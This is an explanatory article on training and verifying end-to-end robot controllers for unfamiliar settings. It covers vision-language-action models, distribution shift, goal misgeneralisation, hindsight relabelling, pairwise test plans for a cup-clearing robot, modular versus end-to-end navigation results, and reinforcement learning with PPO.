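# Robot controllers learned end to end: training them for unfamiliar places and verifying them when training did not cover the conditions of use

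## What an end-to-end robot controller is and what it promises

A robot controller is the software that turns sensor readings into commands for a robot's motors. Engineers have traditionally built controllers as a chain of separate programs, such as one that finds objects in the camera image, one that plans a path and one that drives the joints. An end-to-end controller replaces that chain with a single learned system, nearly always a neural network, that turns raw sensor readings and a goal directly into motor commands.

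In *Motion Planning and Control for Mobile Robot Navigation Using Machine Learning*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2020) trace the idea of end-to-end control to 1995 work by Sebastian Thrun, whose robot approached a target object using a learned mapping from camera, ultrasonic and laser readings to a small set of movements. Since then, the change has mostly been in scale. Current networks have billions of parameters and learn from thousands of hours of robot data, and they also follow written instructions.

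One example is an imagined household robot with wheels, one arm with a gripper, and cameras on its head and wrist. Its job is to clear cups from tables and put them on the kitchen counter in homes it has never entered. Researchers call this kind of test zero-shot because the controller must work in a new place without any training there beforehand.

### The control loop

Every controller, learned or hand-written, runs in a loop. It receives sensor readings and computes a command, and the motors carry the command out. If the arm moves a cup, the next readings show the cup in its new position. The controller's commands therefore partly determine its later inputs, unlike the output of a program that labels photographs.

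The control loop has to run many times a second, but the networks now popular are slow. Most of them are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained networks that take images and a written instruction and output robot actions. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) note that large VLAs produce output only a few times a second, while smooth control needs tens of commands a second. The usual remedy is for the network to output a short run of future actions at once, called an action chunk, which the robot carries out while the network computes the next one. GR00T N1, Nvidia's model for humanoid robots, needs about 64 milliseconds to compute a chunk of 16 actions, which lasts about 133 milliseconds at 120 actions a second. Chunking makes the robot slower to react, because the arm follows commands computed from an older image until the next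 chunk arrives. If someone moves the cup in the meantime, the gripper misses it.

### Modular and end-to-end controllers

In a modular controller, each turn of the loop passes through several stages with defined interfaces, so an engineer can inspect what each stage outputs to the next. In the usual design for a mobile robot, which Xiao and colleagues describe, perception software filters the raw sensor readings and builds a map. A global planner searches the map for a coarse route, which it outputs as a series of waypoints. A local planner uses a finer picture of the immediate surroundings to compute velocities that take the robot to the next waypoint without a collision, and motor controllers turn those velocities into motor commands. For the cup-clearing robot, engineers would add at least a cup detector, an estimate of each cup's position and a grasp planner.

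An end-to-end controller uses one network to map observations to actions, with no interfaces between separate modules. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) compare a delivery drone that has separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control with a household arm that uses a single network. They choose the single network for the arm because household tasks are diverse and unstructured.

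The label "end to end" is used more loosely than the definition suggests. Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, trained a network that directly set the torques at a robot arm's seven joints. Many navigation systems with the same label instead output velocities or turning commands, which an ordinary motor controller carries out. In some recent VLAs, which Kadam and Parsa call hierarchical, one network writes a subtask, such as "pick up the blue cup", and a second network executes it. Strictly speaking, these systems are not end to end, because the two networks are trained separately and a person can read what passes between them.

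### Policy, reward and return

The *state*, written $x$, is everything about the robot and its surroundings that bears on what happens next: joint angles, the position and weight of each cup, the friction of the tabletop. An *observation*, $o$, is what the sensors deliver at one moment. An *action*, $a$, is a command to the motors. A *goal*, $g$, describes what somebody wants done, for instance as a written instruction or a photograph of a cleared table. The *policy*, $\pi$, is the learned function that maps an observation and a goal to an action:

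$$a = \pi(o, g)$$

A *goal-conditioned* policy takes the goal as an input, so one network can pursue many goals. The formula is a simplification. In *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026) write the policy as a probability distribution over a chunk of future actions. The distribution depends on the whole history of observations and actions, and on a context that may include an instruction, a goal image or a description of the robot's body.

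With time steps added, one turn of the loop looks like this:

$$o_t \sim p(o \mid x_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, g), \qquad x_{t+1} \sim p(x \mid x_t, a_t)$$

The state produces an observation, the policy picks an action, and the world moves to a new state. The designer chooses only the policy. The symbol $\sim$ means "drawn from" and is used because the sensors and the world are both partly random.

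The policy receives the observation $o_t$, never the state $x_t$. In the set-up of Levine and colleagues, an observation had about 200,000 numbers, most of them pixels, and the state had only 14 to 32. The state's numbers could not all be read directly from the observation, because an image shows the positions of objects only indirectly. Other parts of a state may not appear in the image at all. An opaque mug seen from the side, for example, looks the same full or empty. Memory can help, since the load on the arm reveals the mug's weight once the gripper has lifted it, but most VLAs use only the current observation. According to Kadam and Parsa, this is because a long history takes a lot of computation, and a policy trained on one may come to rely on signs that accompany the right action without being the reason for it. In a footnote to *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, a paper on a VLA from the company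 Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) concede that they treat the observation as a complete state, an assumption that is common in the field but not true in general.

An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit. At each step a *reward*, $r_t$, scores what has just happened, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode:

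$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t$$

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 each time a cup reaches the counter and 0 at all other moments. If two of three cups end up on the counter, the episode has a return of 2 whether the third is broken on the floor or still safely on the table, because the return includes only what the reward counts. Many versions of the return also multiply later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, raised to a higher power at each step, so that a cup cleared early adds more to the return than one cleared late.

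### Reinforcement learning and imitation learning

Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The robot, or a simulated copy, attempts the task with some variation in its actions, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

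where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the episodes that the policy itself brings about.

Imitation learning starts from demonstrations. A person steers the robot by remote control, and the system records each observation and goal together with the action $a^{*}$ that the person chose. Training then makes the network assign high probability to those actions:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a^{*} \mid o, g)\right]$$

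Here the average runs over the recorded data, and nothing in the formula registers whether the cup reached the counter.

Imitation learning needs no trial and error, but Amin and colleagues point out that an imitating policy can at best match its demonstrations, and that its small errors compound. Reinforcement learning can outperform the demonstrator, but it needs many attempts, some of which break things. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, judged that the algorithms of the time were often not safe or data-efficient enough to learn from scratch in the real world.

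The leading systems of 2025 and 2026 therefore mostly start from imitation, and developers have more recently begun to add reinforcement learning afterwards. A developer takes a network already trained on images and text from the web, trains it further on robot demonstrations, and then refines it for a particular robot or task. Any *physical* practice happens in this last step. Developers include it, according to *RL Token* (2026), because good demonstrations are hard to collect in quantity for some tasks, such as those that demand high precision, and performance suffers as a result. However, Kadam and Parsa call imitation-style fine-tuning on the target robot "the default", and only two of the 22 main models they compare, released from 2023 onwards, have reinforcement learning as a distinctive part of this refinement. Some systems still use an older division of labour, described in *Vision-Language-Action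 Models for Robotics* (2025), in which the VLA sets the course and a separate policy trained by reinforcement learning handles the low-level movement.

### The promised benefits

The oldest argument for end-to-end control is that it saves engineering effort. Levine and colleagues observed that learned policies still relied on hand-engineered components for perception, low-level control and *state estimation*, the computation of quantities such as a cup's position from sensor readings. Once deployed, an end-to-end policy needs no hand-built estimator, so nobody has to decide in advance which quantities matter. The saving can be partial, however. Their own method used the true positions of objects during training, which they supplied by placing the objects in known spots.

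They also expected better perception. They argued that a vision system built on its own is complex and prone to error, and that training the policy usually does nothing to improve it or fit it to the task. Training the whole network together lets the vision layers specialise in what the task requires and the motor layers compensate for the remaining vision errors. For the cup-clearing robot, the position of a mug's rim and handle matters a great deal, but the picture printed on its side hardly matters.

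Versatility became a larger part of the case for end-to-end controllers once policies could read instructions. Mehta and colleagues describe VLAs as a route to general-purpose policies that carry out many different tasks when given a sentence or a visual goal. The owner of the cup-clearing robot would ask it to bring the cups back instead of commissioning a new controller.

Amin and colleagues also say that a policy that learns from its own attempts can correct the mistakes it actually makes in service, become faster and more robust than a person steering the robot by remote control, and "adapt to new deployment conditions". To adapt, the robot has to work in the new conditions while people label the outcomes and sometimes intervene, and the developers then have to retrain the network, so this does not help when the robot first arrives in a new home. Kirk and colleagues likewise argue that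 any policy that goes on learning must already be reasonably good on arrival, or it would not be safe to deploy.

Only one of these benefits, the absence of hand-built stages, follows from the design itself. The others are predictions about what training will achieve, and Xiao and colleagues weigh them against several drawbacks: end-to-end navigation systems had needed large amounts of data, usually came without safety guarantees, and made it hard for engineers to find the cause of a collision. How far the predictions hold in an unfamiliar home depends on how well training prepared the policy for it.

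### Coverage and the three kinds of shift

The *training distribution* is the set of situations met in training, together with how often each was met. The *deployment distribution* is the same thing for use. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the two. Kirk and colleagues express this through a *context*, $c$, which gathers whatever stays fixed within an episode and varies between episodes: for the cup-clearing robot, the home, its lighting, the cups and the request. The policy's expected return in training contexts, minus its expected return in the contexts of use, is the generalisation gap:

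$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \text{training}}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \text{deployment}}[R]$$

A small gap does not by itself make a good robot. One that never picks up a cup has a gap of zero.

*Coverage* is the degree to which the situations that occur in deployment appeared often enough in training. Coverage can be poor even when the training and deployment distributions are identical, and Sinha and colleagues note that a model may then do badly on rare inputs. If one table in 5,000 has a cup balanced on a stack of plates, a training set of 10,000 episodes will contain about two examples, which is very little to learn from. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each clear five tables a day will come across the case about once a day.

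Coverage also depends on what counts as the same situation. A new kitchen matches the training kitchens if the description is only "a room with a table", but not if the images must match pixel for pixel, so somebody has to judge which differences matter to the policy. Kirk and colleagues doubt that any guarantee is possible without assumptions of this sort, since it is easy to construct cases in which the training contexts give no useful information about the new ones.

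Robots normally face some shift between the conditions they were trained in and those they are used in. Roy, Posner and colleagues (2021), in *From Machine Learning to Robotics*, call the assumption that training and use share one distribution "fundamentally untrue of the physical world" because the world keeps changing, robots observe only part of it, and their goals change. A shift can enter the control loop in three places.

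| Where the shift enters | What changes in the loop | Example for the cup-clearing robot |
|---|---|---|
| What the sensors show | The observations, $o$ | Training took place in daylight on wooden tables. The new home has a glass table under a lamp, and each cup appears with its reflection. |
| How the world responds to actions | The next state, $x_{t+1}$, that follows the same observation and the same action | All the cups in training were empty. In the new home some mugs are half full, and the usual quick lift spills the coffee. |
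| Which goals people ask for | The goals, $g$ | Every demonstration ended at the kitchen counter. The new owner wants the cups on a high shelf. |

New rooms belong in the top row because they reach the policy as images unlike those in training, though Kirk and colleagues list a change of location separately, as a change in the starting state.

The three kinds of change require different things of a policy. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts changes partly by whether an expert would act differently because of them. Under the lamp, an expert would reach for the cup the same way, so the policy has to ignore the reflection. The half-full mug has to be lifted more slowly, but a camera at table height doesn't show what is inside, so the same image now requires a different action. A changed request may need no new behaviour,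 as with the rewording "Take the mugs away", or it may need a movement that no demonstration contained, as with the high shelf. A single new object can bring all three kinds of change. A steel travel tumbler reflects the room, weighs more than a teacup, and has a name that may not appear in any of the training instructions.

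## Stating the goal and the operating conditions

Before developers can train or test the cup-clearing robot, they have to decide what counts as success, and in which homes, with which cups and for which requests the robot must succeed. They write down these homes, cups and requests as the robot's operating conditions, also called its operational design domain.

### Coordinates, images and sentences

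Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, treat a goal $g$ as a yes-or-no test on the state, which they write as $s$ instead of $x$:

$$f_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the state } s \text{ satisfies the goal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In two of the three tasks, a simulated arm succeeded if a box ended up within 7 cm of a target point. For the cup-clearing robot, the test might be whether every cup stands upright and unbroken on the counter. People can give the robot a goal in several forms, which differ in how easy success is to test and how much they leave unspecified.

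When a goal is given as coordinates, a program can check whether it was met just by measuring a distance, and can generate thousands of new targets for practice. However, few owners know the coordinates of their kitchen counter, and the robot can use them only if it knows its own position. A target position also doesn't specify whether a cup should be upright.

A goal can also be an image. Some navigation systems in the survey by Xiao and colleagues receive a picture of what the robot should see on arrival. A photograph of a cleared table would show a whole arrangement without words, but somebody has to take it beforehand. It would also show the newspaper and the daylight that happened to be there, with nothing to indicate that these don't matter.

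A sentence is the easiest way for the owner to state the goal, and it can express exceptions such as "leave the blue one". But "clear the table" does not specify where the cups should go or whether to take a half-full one. A person or another model then has to judge whether the result satisfies the request.

### Value functions and unfamiliar goals

A value function estimates the return that can still be earned from a given state. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, added the goal as a second input, so that one network could estimate values for many goals. In the simplest version, the reward $R_g$ is 1 on reaching the goal and 0 at all other times, and the episode ends at the goal. The value under the best policy is

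$$V(s, g) = \max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} R_g(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

If nothing is random and the shortest route takes $d$ steps, this equals $\gamma^{d-1}$. With $\gamma = 0.98$, a state 10 steps from the goal has a value of about 0.83, and one 50 steps away about 0.37. The same state has a different value if the owner wants the cup in the sink instead. If a robot has an accurate $V(s, g)$ and can predict the results of its actions, it can pick the action that leads to the highest value for the current goal.

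No robot can practise every goal from every state. Schaul and colleagues therefore laid out the known values in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and looked for short lists of numbers $\phi(s)$ and $\psi(g)$ whose product reproduces the entries:

$$V(s, g) \approx \phi(s) \cdot \psi(g)$$

Networks then learn to compute both lists, which gives an estimate even for a state and a goal that never occurred together. In a small grid world, the estimates were useful for the half of the goals left out of training. In a maze with four rooms, a network trained on goals in three rooms could guide an agent to goals in the fourth. The maze result depended on describing states and goals with the same features, and on training that included states in the fourth room.

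Goals outside such small worlds are harder to cover. Xiao and colleagues conclude that training data usually cover the range of things a robot will perceive easily, but the range of goals it will be given only with difficulty. A robot that has learned to avoid obstacles and reach a point one metre away may fail when the point is 100 metres away, even though the obstacles look the same. One third of the 43 end-to-end methods they surveyed could not take a goal from the user, while all 31 of the other methods could. They suggest that the difficulty of covering goals may be one reason, but their survey predates VLAs. Pretraining on text has since made unfamiliar wordings less of a problem, but it does not teach the robot movements it has never practised.

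### Relabelling a failed episode

A robot rewarded only for success may earn no reward early in training. Hindsight relabelling, the method of Andrychowicz and colleagues, makes use of failed attempts by treating what the robot did achieve as the goal. If the robot drops a cup on the way to the counter, for example, the place where the cup landed can become the goal. The reward after each step is 0 if the goal is then met and −1 otherwise.

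| Step | What happens | Reward for "cup on the counter" | Reward for "cup at the table's edge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gripper closes on the cup | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | The arm lifts the cup | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | The arm carries the cup towards the counter | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | The cup slips and lands upright at the table's edge | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | The arm moves on without the cup | −1 | 0 |
| Total | | −5 | −3 |

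With the original goal, every step has the same reward, so the rewards do not distinguish useful steps, such as the grasp and the lift, from the others. The method stores each step twice, once with the original goal and once with the goal that the final state satisfies. The second copy records a successful attempt to move a cup to the table's edge. This copy is valid because the goal affects which actions the robot chooses but not what those actions do to the cup. The method requires an *off-policy* training algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen under a different policy or goal.

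The substitute goal can come from points in the episode other than its end. The best strategy in the experiments gave each step four or eight goals drawn from moments after that step. For step 2, one of these could be "cup in the air above the table", which makes the step an example of lifting.

The basic algorithm solved none of the three simulated tasks (pushing, sliding and picking up an object) without relabelling, but solved all three almost perfectly with it. Training on many goals also sped up learning, so the paper recommends it even to developers who care about only one goal. On a real arm, the policy for picking up a box succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after retraining with 1 cm of random error in its observations. A separate network located the box in the camera image, so this was not end-to-end control.

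Relabelling needs a way to turn an outcome into a goal. If goals are coordinates, a program can read off the cup's position, and if they are images, the last camera frame can serve. If they are sentences, a person or a model has to describe what happened, and a wrong description teaches the policy a wrong meaning. Relabelling also cannot supply an outcome that never occurs. For the pick-up task, Andrychowicz and colleagues at first had to start half the episodes with the box already in the gripper, but later found they could avoid this by placing some targets on the table instead of in the air. In the cup example, relabelling also counts a dropped cup as a success.

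### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A policy can earn the correct reward throughout training and still learn the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where a policy stays capable in new conditions but earns little reward because it appears to pursue something else.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses CoinRun as its main example. In this simple video game, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points, for reaching the coin. The researchers trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles to the right-hand end, but they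 generally ignored the coin. During training, an agent that moved right to the end of the level had always received the same reward as one that was trying to get the coin.

The agent might instead have learned to go to the wall at the end of the level. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. Yet the agent's value function gave the highest values to positions next to the wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the value function had therefore learned different goals, both of them wrong.

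Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test that separates this from plain incompetence. For a path $\tau$ through the environment, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is its probability if some goal-seeking agent produced it, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is its probability if a device without a goal did. Goal misgeneralisation means that the test reward is low and that, on average,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

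In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced a path leading to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. People would have to infer a household robot's learned goal from its behaviour, as with the permeable wall.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. A later replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to learn to find coins anywhere. The original 100,000 levels varied in many ways, but not in the way needed to separate the two goals. Similarly, if the counter is the brightest surface in every training kitchen, the cup-clearing robot may learn to take cups to the brightest surface. Adding a few kitchens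 with dark counters might prevent this, but adding thousands more with bright ones would not.

### Keeping the scene and changing the instruction

A VLA can fail to pursue its stated goal because it ignores the instruction. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA on two large sets of real robot demonstrations with the instructions hidden, so it could use only the images. Its action loss, the error that training reduces, fell to 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the same model with instructions. In SimplerEnv, a simulator whose images look different from the training data, the model without instructions had a success rate near zero, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary model.

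The comparison shows that a low training loss is no evidence that a policy follows instructions. It does not show that the ordinary model ignored its instructions, and the unfamiliar images may also have contributed to the failure. LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, gave a cleaner result. On the three parts of LIBERO where each scene had a single task, the model without instructions succeeded in 86.0% to 99.6% of attempts, close to the ordinary model's 92.0% to 98.8%. On the part where the same scene allowed several tasks, the model without instructions succeeded in 9.8% of attempts and the ordinary model in 97.4%.

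Lian and colleagues explain this with a bound from information theory. With $o$ for the image and $g$ for the instruction, it reads

$$I(g; a \mid o) \le H(g \mid o)$$

The left side measures how much the instruction reveals about the action to someone who has already seen the image, and the right side measures how uncertain the instruction is given the image. If every picture of a table with cups comes with the request "clear the cups", the right side is zero, and the demonstrations cannot teach the policy to depend on the words. If four requests are equally common for the same picture, the right side is 2 bits.

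The paper therefore advises developers to collect demonstrations in scenes that allow several tasks. For existing data, it adds a training term that favours actions that reveal more about the instruction than the image already does. This raised the success rate in SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. On a real arm with a block of an unfamiliar colour, it raised successes from 2 to 9 out of 30, so 70% of attempts still failed.

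The same reasoning leads to a test. A policy that ignores its goal produces the same spread of outcomes from a given scene whatever the request. Suppose that $n$ requests are all feasible in the scene and that no final state satisfies two of them. For such a policy, the chances of satisfying each request then add up to at most 1, so its average success rate is limited:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{success on } g_i) \le \frac{1}{n}$$

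A policy that ignores the instruction can score at most 25% when each scene is tested equally often with four different requests, however skilful the robot is. The same policy could score 100% if each scene came only with its usual request. The tester therefore has to keep the scene the same and change the instruction.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduces a benchmark of this kind, LIBERO-CF, which pairs unchanged LIBERO scenes with other feasible instructions. VLAs often kept performing well-practised behaviours regardless of the instruction. Rewording a request without changing its meaning is also a useful test, since the outcome should stay the same. LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark used in *CounterAlign* (2026), has separate tests for a reworded instruction and a changed task. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) used negated, empty and swapped instructions, which it acknowledges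 are very basic. It suggests that requests involving several objects, such as putting a red cup behind a blue bowl, would provide stronger evidence.

### Writing the operating conditions as factors

A phrase such as "works in ordinary homes" is too vague to test. Developers can make it testable by listing the factors that vary between homes and giving each one a range. A sheet for the cup-clearing robot might look like this, with four levels of each factor for testing:

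| Factor | Range | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on the table | 50 to 5,000 lux | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Tabletop | Four materials | Wood | Patterned cloth | White laminate | Glass |
| Cup | Four types, up to 500 g with contents | Ceramic mug | Paper cup | Clear glass | Steel tumbler |
| Contents | Empty to three-quarters full | Empty | A quarter full | Half full | Three-quarters full |
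| Request | Four requests | All cups to the counter | All cups to the sink | All cups to the low shelf | Only the cup nearest the window to the counter |

The sheet also needs fixed limits, such as a level floor, two to six cups, and nobody within a metre of the arm. Someone or something has to be able to check each limit. The robot can use its cameras to estimate the light level, but to know what is in a steel tumbler it has to rely on the tumbler's weight or on what the owner says.

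Five factors with four levels each give $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations, but a suitable plan can cover every *pair* of levels, such as a paper cup on a glass table, in 16 runs. This is the minimum, because any two factors have 16 pairs of levels. In the plan below, the three digits in each cell are the levels of cup, contents and request, in that order.

| | Wood | Patterned cloth | White laminate | Glass |
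|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 lux | 1 1 1 | 2 3 4 | 3 4 2 | 4 2 3 |
| 200 lux | 2 2 2 | 1 4 3 | 4 3 1 | 3 1 4 |
| 1,000 lux | 3 3 3 | 4 1 2 | 1 2 4 | 2 4 1 |
| 5,000 lux | 4 4 4 | 3 2 1 | 2 1 3 | 1 3 2 |

For example, the top right cell is a run at 50 lux on a glass table, with steel tumblers a quarter full and a request to put them all on the low shelf. The five factors form 10 pairs, which give 160 pairs of levels, 16 for each pair of factors. Each run covers 10 pairs of levels, so the 16 runs cover all 160 exactly once.

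The plan covers only a quarter of the combinations of *three* levels, 160 out of 640. A clear glass on a glass table in dim light may be almost invisible to the cameras, and no run includes it. Separate runs test a clear glass on a glass table at 200 lux, a clear glass on white laminate at 50 lux, and a steel tumbler on a glass table at 50 lux. The robot could pass all three runs and still fail in a home that combines a clear glass, a glass table and dim light.

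One run per pair is also weak evidence of reliability. A robot that fails 30% of the time under some combination of conditions has a 70% chance of passing its only run there. If it fails, any of the 10 pairs in that run might be responsible. The plan gives rare and common conditions equal weight, so the share of runs passed may differ from the success rate in use. It also doesn't test conditions missing from the sheet, such as a table that wobbles.

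Testers also cannot tell from this plan whether the robot follows its instructions. Any two of the 16 runs have at most one level in common, so the same scene never appears with two different requests. Testers can fix this by repeating each of the 16 scenes with the other three requests, which makes 64 runs in total. A policy that ignores the request would then succeed in at most 16 of them on average.

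## Choosing what to learn and training it by reinforcement learning

Once the operating conditions are written down, the developers of the cup-clearing robot have to decide which parts of the controller should be learned. They could train one network for the whole job, train separate modules, or stack a few learned layers. Their choice determines which changes in a new home can disrupt the controller and limits the training methods they can use.

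### Joint training from images to torques

Levine and colleagues asked whether training perception and control together gives a better policy than training them separately. Their network was tiny by current standards, with seven layers and 92,000 parameters. It turned a camera image and the arm's joint readings into motor torques twenty times a second. The robot had to hang a coat hanger on a rack, insert a block into a shape-sorting cube, fit the claw of a toy hammer under a nail, and screw a cap onto a bottle.

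Direct reinforcement learning of such a network would have taken a prohibitive number of attempts on a real robot. Levine and colleagues instead used a method called guided policy search. Simple controllers with access to the true state learn the task by trial and error, and the network learns to produce the same actions from images. With $\ell(\tau)$ for the total cost of an attempt $\tau$, the problem is

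$$\min_{p,\,\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p}\left[\ell(\tau)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad p(a \mid x) = \pi(a \mid x)$$

Here $p$ stands for the simple controllers, and $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the network's choice of action in state $x$, averaged over the images that the state could produce. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The robot holds the target object, such as the bottle, in its left gripper and moves it to one of several known positions. Each position has its own controller.
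2. The right arm attempts the task a few times under each controller. The controller's action is a linear function of the state plus some random variation.
3. The algorithm fits a local model of how each action changes the state.
4. It uses the model to find a controller with a lower cost. The new controller has to stay close to the old one, because the model is accurate only near the recorded attempts. A penalty also discourages actions that differ from the network's.
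5. The network trains on the recorded images to output the controllers' actions.
6. The algorithm adjusts the penalty to bring the controllers and the network closer together. It repeats steps 4 to 6, then returns to step 2 for new attempts.

The penalty in step 4 addresses a weakness of plain imitation. A network that copies a finished controller makes small errors, which take the robot into states missing from the data, where it makes larger ones. In guided policy search, the controllers also move towards the network, so the data come to cover the states the network reaches. A partly trained network never has to drive the arm during training.

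Even this end-to-end policy began with separate training. Levine and colleagues first trained the vision layers to predict the target's position from 1,000 images, and ran 15 rounds of controller training without the image network. They then trained the vision layers and controller together. They report that the jointly trained policies performed better than was possible with vision layers trained only to predict positions, and that they were more consistent and generalised better.

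These tests covered new positions of familiar objects and some visual distractions, but not unfamiliar homes. The researchers also had to cover the robot's left arm with cloth so that the network couldn't use the arm's appearance to locate the object, and developers can't hide every such misleading cue in a stranger's kitchen.

### End-to-end and modular navigation in six homes

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022) strongly supports modular design for robots finding objects in a home. The study compared classical, modular and end-to-end methods in six homes where the robot had no map or earlier experience. The end-to-end policy succeeded in 77% of attempts in simulation but only 23% in the real homes. The modular system, which also had learned parts, succeeded in 90% of real-home attempts.

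The study attributes the fall to the difference between simulated and real images. Modular systems can keep much of that difference from reaching their later stages. In *MOPA* (2023), for example, one module detects objects and another places them on a map. Real and simulated sofas produce different camera images, but both can become the same labelled patch on the map. A planner developed on simulated maps therefore receives familiar input in a real home, as long as the detector identifies objects correctly. An end-to-end policy does not separate these stages, so unfamiliar images can affect every layer.

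Other work on navigation also favours modular methods for the move to real robots. *Building Intelligent Autonomous Navigation Agents* (2021) reports that two modular systems performed about as well on a real robot as in simulation, and that end-to-end methods typically suffer from visual and physical differences between simulation and the real world. *MOPA* adds that developers of modular systems can reuse pretrained components, but notes that end-to-end policies had come close to perfect on the simpler task of reaching a given position.

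The 23% figure isn't enough to choose a design for the cup-clearing robot, because the policy behind it was trained in simulation, whereas current VLAs learn largely from real camera images. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of using a single network from the effect of training it on simulated images. Navigation also has a convenient intermediate product, a map, while it is much harder to write down everything that matters for lifting a half-full mug. A developer could reasonably use a modular system to drive between the table and the counter and an end-to-end policy to control the arm.

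### The layers of Helix 02

In *Introducing Helix 02*, the humanoid robot maker Figure describes another way to divide the work. Its Helix 02 controller has three learned layers that run at different speeds.

| Layer | What it receives | What it outputs | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | The scene and a request in words | Goals, as lists of numbers | Slow |
| System 1 | System 2's goals, camera images, fingertip touch and joint positions | Target positions for all joints | 200 times a second |
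| System 0 | System 1's targets, joint positions and the motion of the body | Motor commands | 1,000 times a second |

System 0, which has 10 million parameters, keeps the robot balanced. It learned to follow more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement by reinforcement learning in simulation, with heavy domain randomisation. Because it was trained to follow human movement, the engineers did not have to write separate rewards for walking, turning and crouching. Figure says System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

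Helix 02, which Figure calls a single neural system, has layers with interfaces between them. An engineer can interpret the joint targets that System 1 sends to System 0, but the lists of numbers from System 2 have no obvious meaning. The division also means that System 0 receives no images, so a glass table or a strange lamp in a new home cannot disrupt it directly. A slippery floor or a heavy load still can, and so can bad targets from System 1, which is still exposed to unfamiliar images.

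As evidence, Figure offers a four-minute video of a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 actions, without help. The design can evidently complete a long task, but Figure gives no success rate, so nobody outside the company can tell how often it does.

### Policy gradients and PPO

Whichever parts the developers decide to learn, a reinforcement learning algorithm has to turn rewards into changes to the network's parameters, $\theta$. The most direct method is the policy gradient. If $J$ is the expected return, the gradient is

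$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, g)\right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which to change the parameters so that the action becomes more likely. The *advantage*, $A_t$, measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from the same situation. Amin and colleagues estimate it from the next $N$ rewards and a learned value function:

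$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the cup-clearing robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it finishes, so the value is minus the expected number of remaining steps. Before it reaches for a cup, the value is −60. If it holds the cup ten steps later and the value is −40, the advantage is $-10 - 40 + 60 = 10$, and training makes the actions it took in those ten steps more likely. If the cup slips instead and the value after ten steps is −75, the advantage is −25, and training makes the actions less likely.

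The gradient is reliable only near the policy that collected the data, so a large update can ruin a working policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in 2017, removes the incentive to move far. It uses the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, g)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t, g)}$$

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)\right]$$

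Training maximises $L$. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest limit. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the advantage of 10, the objective rises from 10 to 12 as the ratio rises from 1 to 1.2, and then stays at 12. With the advantage of −25, it rises from −25 to −20 as the ratio falls from 1 to 0.8, and then stays at −20. If the bad action has instead become 1.5 times as likely, the minimum is the unclipped value, −37.5, so making the action less likely still increases the objective.

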